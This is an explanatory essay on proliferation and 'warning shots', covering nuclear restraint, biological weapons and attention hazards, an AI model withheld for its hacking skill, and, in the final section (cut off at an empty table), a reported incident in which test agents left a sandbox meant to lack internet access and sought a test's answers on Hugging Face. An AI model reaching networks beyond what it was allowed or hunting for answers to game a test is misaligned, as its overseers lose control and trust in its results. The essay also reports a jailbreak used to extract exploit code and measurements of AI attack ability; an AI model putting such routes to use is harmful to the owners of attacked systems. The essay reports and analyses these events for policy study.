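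By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and a new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end South Africa's isolation. He ordered the weapons dismantled, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want to leave the weapons to its successors. The reasons for having them had disappeared, and foreign pressure mattered partly because the government now cared about foreign opinion.

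Argentina and Brazil followed a similar course but never built a weapon. The 1974 estimate gave Argentina an even chance of becoming a minor nuclear power, partly because of its rivalry with Brazil. Both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

#### Inherited weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, including about 1,900 warheads for long-range weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan also inherited nuclear weapons. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have used its missiles, though it had engineers who might eventually have found a way. Ukraine also badly needed foreign money and recognition.

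In December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. The case proves little about why countries do not build a bomb, since Ukraine never decided to build one. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, which has made it harder to persuade other governments that such promises can replace nuclear weapons.

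#### A norm against the bomb

Asterisk suggests that a global norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. It links this norm to the horrific details that emerged from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which led many leaders to look for other ways to be secure. If that is right, the demonstration of 1945 restrained many countries in the long run, even though it drove the Soviet Union to build its own bomb faster. The idea is hard to test because a government that obeys the norm behaves like one that has no use for a bomb. In 1974, American analysts saw strong public opposition to nuclear weapons in four wealthy countries, which is some evidence for the norm. But these countries may also have had less need for a bomb, since three were in NATO and the fourth, Sweden, was far from needing to act alone.

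### What the statistical studies find

Political scientists have tried to separate these causes by comparing all countries, year by year, since the 1940s. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) found that states were more likely to seek the bomb if they had the industrial means and faced military threats. They were less likely to if a great power protected them or if they depended heavily on foreign trade. This fits South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on exports and American protection.

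Research on nuclear trade supports the suppliers' caution. In *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann (2012) found that countries receiving help with civilian nuclear technology were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they felt threatened, a pattern that India fits well.

The evidence on the treaty itself is weaker. Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not clearly reduced proliferation worldwide. The governments that joined may already have decided against a bomb.

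All of these results rest on very few cases, because only ten states have built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa. Researchers also disagree about when several of the programmes began. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested many of the proposed causes and found that few held up under changes to the statistical model and few predicted new cases well. The studies help rule out the idea that ability alone leads to a bomb, but they cannot measure how much each policy contributed.

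### How much the Indian test changed

Seven states built the bomb between 1945 and 1974, or about one every four years. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have done so in the 52 years since, or about one every 17 years. Part of the response to the Indian test was already under way before the test, so the test may not explain all of the slowdown.

The treaty's membership rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, according to Asterisk. Some of the most important new members, including West Germany and Italy, had been preparing to ratify before the test and were waiting to settle their inspection arrangements. The exporters' list had also taken three years to prepare.

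The test probably brought France and the Soviet Union into the London talks sooner, and it made Canada stricter with South Korea. It also drew the US government's attention to nuclear spread. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, American intelligence had not prepared an overall estimate of the problem since the 1960s because of a lack of interest in the White House.

The test hastened Pakistan's programme but did not set off a wider rush to build bombs, even though it showed that a poor country could make one with equipment meant for research. The agencies had correctly predicted that wealthy countries would pay little attention to India's example.

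Governments responded differently to Hiroshima in 1945 and to India's test in 1974, largely because those able to act on the news were in different positions. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945, but in 1974 most of the alarmed governments either had one or lived under an ally's protection. They lost some sales by restricting exports, but the burden fell mainly on their customers. They also controlled the equipment that a new programme would need. Pakistan, which had neither a bomb nor a reliable protector, reacted much as the Soviet Union had.

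### The treaty under strain

Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as did the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

The final dispute at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five official nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*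 (2026) also blames their resistance, along with the Iran war.

Failed conferences do not cancel anyone's legal obligations. But non-nuclear states gave up the bomb partly in exchange for the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, and those powers are moving away from disarmament. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counts 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years after decades of decline. It reports that some world leaders now describe nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack, and that several European states want closer arrangements with France's nuclear forces.

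Iran is the most immediate problem. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the key sites since the first attacks. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board demanded access in June 2026 but did not refer Iran to the Security Council.

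The IAEA's last estimate, as of the day the June 2025 war began, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's measure, though Iran would normally enrich it further before making weapons. The agency can no longer establish how much of this uranium there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

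Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the treaty. In September 2026 a member of parliament, Hosseinali Haji Deligani, proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing that two rounds of attacks had shown membership brought only harm. The Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) reported that another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that senior officials had ruled this out and that Iran should withdraw only once it had a weapon. By 23 November the head of the parliament's national security committee was saying that parliament would quickly pass an exit law if the leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). Melnikova (2026) writes in Izvestia that Russia and China do not support withdrawal.

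## Biological weapons: a treaty, a secret programme and a warning that advertised the weapon

Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because every bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to get. Biological weapons, which use germs or poisons from living things, need no ingredient that is as hard to get. Many of the germs occur in nature, and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapons laboratories. A biological weapons programme depends mostly on knowledge and skill, so it resembles AI more closely than the nuclear cases do.

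### The American renunciation and the treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The programme had just begun to succeed after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile but continued research on defences.

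Nixon's stated reason was that the weapons were unpredictable and might start epidemics around the world, which could also reach the country that started them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, had instead argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons and gained little from germ weapons, but had a lot to lose if its research showed poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

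An accident had also put the government under pressure. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the scandal turned many people against chemical and biological weapons. In its official history, the State Department calls Nixon's decision unilateral and says it was meant to prepare the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using either kind of weapon in war.

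In the same announcement, Nixon (1969) supported the aims of a British draft treaty banning biological warfare, but said the United States would seek "necessary safeguards". The treaty that followed, the Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have.

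The convention has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders had long opposed foreign inspectors, and the American government did not insist on them because it thought the weapons had little military value. Members later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

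### The programme that grew under the treaty

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly worked on biological weapons. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, which made it by far the largest in history.

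In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Firm evidence of the wider programme came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak. As president, he later admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme throughout the Cold War, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

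The programme existed partly because many of the people running it did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 and wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses.

American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. If he is right, American intelligence was undermining the restraint that its own government had announced.

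Alibek's account is good evidence of what the scientists and officers believed, but the leaders who approved the expansion may have had other motives. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded them in the early 1970s that new methods in genetics could produce better weapons. Military money also helped Soviet biology recover from Stalin's suppression of genetics. Without inspections, the government could pursue both aims with little risk of exposure, and a supposed American programme was a convenient justification.

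Inspections might not have revealed everything, but they could have given each side some evidence about the other. American restraint was real, but it did not reassure the government that mattered most. The wider record is better, as the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2006 that fewer states had biological weapons programmes than 15 years earlier and that no state was known to have helped a terrorist group obtain such weapons.

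### The al-Qaeda memorandum

In November 2001, as the Taliban were losing control of Afghanistan, the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100. According to his account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November, the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of the desktop, which held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997.

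One of the documents is a message that al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, listing what he had learned from a book about biological and chemical weapons. *Revisiting Al-Qa\`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes the key passage. Despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Zawahiri wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this by "repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them simply, "with easily available materials".

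Most of the documents were in Arabic, so the English is probably a translation. The Associated Press article *Kabul computer revealed files by top al Qaida officials* (2001) contains a shorter version with trivial differences in wording.

The evidence that the message is genuine is fairly strong, even though it reached the public through a looter. The Journal reported that American officials had confirmed the files were authentic. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reported that an intelligence official separately said al-Qaeda appeared to have used the computer. Near Kandahar, hundreds of kilometres away, American forces also found letters to al-Zawahiri from a scientist working on the same project.

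Al-Zawahiri did not say whose warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he meant those of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997, during a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq, Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said, with great exaggeration, that the same amount of anthrax spread over Washington would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar was reportedly found in Afghanistan too, though this is less certain than al-Zawahiri's message.

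George Tenet, CIA director at the time, gave another explanation. He wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. On his account, the group was imitating an attack rather than responding to a warning.

Al-Qaeda's general interest in such weapons predated both events. According to Pita and Gunaratna, when al-Qaeda formalised its organisation in the early 1990s, it included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. If al-Zawahiri's account is accurate, American warnings steered a group that already wanted to kill large numbers of people towards a particular kind of weapon.

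#### Attention hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this effect an attention hazard, the risk that comes from drawing notice to ideas or facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must work out which of many possible methods are worth pursuing, and a public debate about a country's worst vulnerabilities helps them choose.

The al-Qaeda message fits this definition closely. Al-Zawahiri learned about the weapons from books and scientific journals, and he noted that his enemies had been thinking about them since before the First World War. The information had been available for decades, but he had not thought to look for it.

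Bostrom distinguishes this from an idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without the details. His examples include the demonstration that a nuclear bomb is possible. Other governments learned this from Hiroshima. He also warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because people infer that anything worth hiding must be valuable. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov drew that conclusion from the missing articles on fission. Bostrom still expects research into most dangers to reduce them on balance.

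### Interest without ability

Al-Qaeda gave its new project a starting budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that recruiting a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and the group found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government microbiologist. Ahmed travelled to Europe to make contacts and buy supplies, but he could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. He was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

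His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He worked on the project near Kandahar for several months in 2001, until the American invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the site. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American review published in 2005, found that al-Qaeda's programme was extensive, well organised and further along than analysts had believed before the war. One counterterrorism official said the intelligence agencies had "entirely missed" its scale. The commission doubted the reliability of some reports indicating that al-Qaeda had grown its preferred agent, which the commission did not name. It still agreed with the pre-war judgement that the group had little ability to cause mass casualties.

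The invasion makes this failure harder to interpret, because nobody knows what al-Qaeda might have achieved with five more years. Aum Shinrikyo is better evidence that the work was difficult. The cult had plenty of money and equipment, and its legal status as a religious organisation gave it tax exemptions and some protection from official scrutiny. Yet the only anthrax it obtained was a harmless vaccine strain. Members sprayed it from a building in Tokyo in 1993, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult then turned to nerve gas and killed about 20 people in two attacks.

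Pita and Gunaratna conclude that making a biological weapon takes a team with several kinds of expertise, and that the team must learn much of what it needs to know through practice rather than reading. Even the American and Soviet programmes, with large staffs and state funding, had to abandon some lines of research. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo could find out that biological weapons were powerful far more easily than they could learn to make them.

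Both groups lacked skill, and neither is reliably known to have obtained a dangerous strain. Germs are much easier to find than enriched uranium, but controls on the collections that hold them may still have hindered both groups.

Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the American army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI was right, one person with both the skill and the material carried out the attack, and the government had employed him to defend against attacks of this kind.

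### Warning people without helping attackers

Some researchers expect AI to supply part of the knowledge that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued in 2023 that chatbots might remove some of the barriers that earlier biological weapons efforts faced. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Announcements like this alert governments to a danger, but they can also suggest to an attacker which tool to try.

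The harm from the interest a warning attracts depends on how many of the newly interested could succeed. In a hypothetical example, ten groups want a biological weapon and each has a 1% chance of making one, so the expected number of successes is 0.1. A warning that doubles the number of groups adds another 0.1. If AI raises each group's chance to 10%, the same warning adds one expected success. The warning is still worth giving if it leads to safeguards that cut each group's chance by more than half.

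The example probably overstates the effect of any one new warning about AI. In 1999 al-Zawahiri could say that he had overlooked these weapons, but by 2026 nearly everyone who wants to cause mass harm must have heard that AI might help them. Specific information, such as which model gives useful answers or how someone got past its safeguards, now increases the danger more than another general warning does.

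Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that information has become a greater security concern in biology than materials. They recommend considering how much a finding would help good and bad actors, then releasing it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. For AI, that could mean giving the details of a dangerous ability to governments and other developers while publishing only the general result.

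Dangerous research is hard to keep secret once a dispute about it becomes public. In late 2011, American government advisers asked two journals to withhold the details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The request drew worldwide attention to the experiments, and the journals published both papers in 2012 after the advisers changed their minds.

Another case shows how withholding information can do harm. In 2013 scientists who thought they had found a new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no treatment. Other researchers later found that an existing treatment worked, and they might have found this out sooner with the full data.

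The timing of a warning also matters. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add safeguards before announcing it and tighten them later. The developer of an open-weight model has to discover the ability before release, because afterwards it can warn people about the copies but cannot change them.

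## Claude Mythos: a model withheld as dangerous, April to June 2026

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it planned to release larger versions in stages while watching for misuse. That August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing power. OpenAI's decision had delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

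### The announcement of April 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic withheld a model because of a danger that was much easier to document. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

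Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and promised participants up to $100 million of free use.

The company withheld the model to give defenders a head start, because it did not expect to stop these abilities from spreading. It wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to safety. It treated the new abilities as a reason for caution, and also as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

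Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. That may have been a further reason, but it does not account for the results of outside tests.

### What the British tests measured

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. One kind was capture-the-flag challenges, which test skills in isolation by having a model find a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

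The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had ever completed the attack. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

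The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

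### How close OpenAI was

Anthropic's lead on these tests was short. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that OpenAI's model was already generally available.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares GPT-5.5 with the first version of Mythos Preview and a newer one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a LessWrong essay by a security tester, adds results from ExploitBench. This benchmark measures whether a model can write a working program that takes advantage of a flaw (an exploit) in the software that runs code in web browsers.

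| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step network attack, completed | 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial simulation, completed | None; newer version 3 of 10 | None |
| ExploitBench, full takeover | 16–18 of 41 flaws | 1–2 of 41 flaws |

GPT-5.5 had therefore matched the first version of Mythos at moving through an undefended network, but was far behind at building exploits. According to the LessWrong essay, Anthropic's stated reason for withholding Mythos was its skill at building exploits and finding unknown flaws. GPT-5.5 was also much cheaper to run, which matters to an attacker with a limited budget.

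### The small-model studies

Other researchers tried to show that much weaker models could do the same work. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws, took the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had published and showed it to a range of models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis". All eight models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

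A second company, Vidoc Security, used two models already on sale. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

AISLE had helped its models a great deal by showing them only the relevant piece of code, with background and hints about what might be wrong with it. Mythos had received a whole program and a general request to find a security flaw. When another security company, Semgrep, told existing models which file to examine but not what to look for, none identified either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. Semgrep's test included Opus 4.6, the model that had succeeded for Vidoc, so the tools and instructions around a model evidently matter a lot.

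AISLE's first test also could not show whether the models could recognise safe code, because it contained only vulnerable code. A model that called everything vulnerable would have got a perfect score. When Fort later showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one reliably recognised it as safe, and another did so occasionally. Three others invented flaws in every run.

False alarms matter more in a large program. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all 10, but also half of the sound functions, produces about 5,000 reports, and someone has to check them all to find the 10 real flaws. Fort, whose company sells systems for checking a model's answers, takes this as support for his view that such systems matter more than the model.

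AISLE also asked its models only to reason about exploits, not to build and test them. Its study shows that analysing a known flaw did not require Mythos, but not whether a small model could have found the flaw unaided or used it in an attack.

Results from real software are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, had Mythos scan its code, and it found one minor flaw. He called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Fort says that AISLE's own system then found six flaws that Mythos had missed. But cURL is one of the most thoroughly checked programs. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws in April, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. This is the best evidence that Glasswing was useful to defenders.

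### A voluntary order

The American government first responded formally eight weeks after the announcement, when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. The White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited AI executives to attend, but abruptly postponed it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) required officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model could then choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software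 flaws and distributing fixes.

The order did not restrict any model, and one clause specified that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The voluntary part also became weaker during drafting. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some in the industry wanted 14.

### The directive of 12 June

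On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before the release and had received its approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

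Three days later, the government changed course. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. It could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

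Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had alarmed officials. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

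Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

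Anthropic later tested whether other models could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models did, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models tested could also demonstrate, as Fable 5 had, how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, the directive kept very little from foreign intelligence services, because they could get the same help from other models.

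#### How the government withdrew it

The government partly reversed itself on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for five more days.

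On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. His stated reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The reporters Frenkel and Swanson write that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

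Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but refused harmless programming requests more often. The government could point to the filter and the commitments as results of the shutdown. But the company had already been working with officials on pre-release testing, and the filter, the main change to the model, blocked a technique that, by Anthropic's account, had only led the model to do routine defensive work.

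### The legal and practical criticisms

The main legal objection is that using an AI model over the internet may not be an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

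The government's best reply may be that a foreign company could distill the model, using its answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules for foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which people can read, but not the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work back from that form to the source code. By analogy, the mere possibility of distillation should not turn access into an export.

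Lutnick had also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, yet his order covered foreign nationals from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The order was withdrawn a week later.

Other critics objected to how the government had made the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials had published neither the order nor their reasons, and that it was unclear why they had singled out one company. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That made it plausible to suspect retaliation, though nobody has shown that it was the motive. According to S&P Global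 (2026), an official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls the order "tantamount to a blanket ban", because nobody could quickly separate American users from foreign ones. The order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had built it for, while leaving attackers free to use other models. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) adds that controls on digital goods have historically worked much worse than controls on physical ones.

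That record mostly concerns goods that people can copy, but a developer can withdraw a closed model. Anthropic removed two of the world's most capable models from every user in an evening. No government could have recalled published weights that way, and nobody could take back what the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima. The June directive's weakness was that officials could stop access to Fable 5 but not to the other models that could do the same thing.

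The directive also does less than some people hope a warning shot would achieve. The government never ordered Anthropic to stop developing such models, and its order formally left Americans free to use them. It wanted to prevent rivals from gaining the ability, much as nuclear suppliers in the 1970s restricted their customers while keeping their own bombs.

### Did the announcement speed up rivals?

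OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.5 in response to Claude Mythos. Developing a leading model takes months, so most of the work must have come before 7 April, though OpenAI could have adjusted the release in the few weeks that remained.

AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, before it had reported on Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. At that pace, a developer whose model can handle tasks only half as long is less than five months behind. Both models exceeded that trend by a wide margin, which suggests that the two companies had made similar advances separately.

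Anthropic also says it did not train Mythos specifically to hack. The ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which every leading developer was already pursuing for commercial reasons. A rival did not need to know about Mythos to develop a similar model. In 1945, by contrast, the Soviet Union learned that an enormous and otherwise useless investment would produce a working bomb.

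The case is less clear for developers further behind. Companies that publish open-weight models usually trail by some months, which gave them time to react. They learned from the announcement that finding software flaws was a valuable skill and that a model could do it at expert level, and the news may have helped them raise money or win government support. Withholding Mythos probably slowed them in one way, because without access they could not distil it by training their own models on its outputs. This barrier weakened once Anthropic released Fable 5, although Fable 5's safeguards blocked many of the most relevant answers.

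AISI could provide better evidence by testing versions of rival models that existed before 7 April. If they scored nearly as well as GPT-5.5, the announcement could not have caused the result. Rivals' internal records would also help. A sudden shift of staff and computing power to hacking skills after that date would suggest that the announcement had an effect, but budgets set for those skills the previous winter would suggest that rivals were already working on them.

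Using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, AISI estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.2 months, close to the rate for hacking. If the announcement led the slower developers to focus more on hacking, their models' hacking scores should start to rise faster than their programming scores some months after April 2026. If both keep rising together, the more likely explanation is that models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, and that Anthropic's silence would have changed little except how soon defenders began repairing their software.

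## The Hugging Face break-in: an AI accident and the response to it, July to December 2026

In April AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos could break into a well-defended network. OpenAI was testing its models in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets for download. Hugging Face had working defences, and nobody had told the models to attack it. The damage was small, but the break-in is the closest thing so far to a public warning shot about AI.

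### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. To see their full ability, it had left off many of the safeguards its customers encounter, and it ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

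The models worked as agents, meaning each copy carried out a long series of actions without supervision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on a task rarely gave up. Some reached the internet, shared what they found with other agents, and looked for the answers on Hugging Face.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
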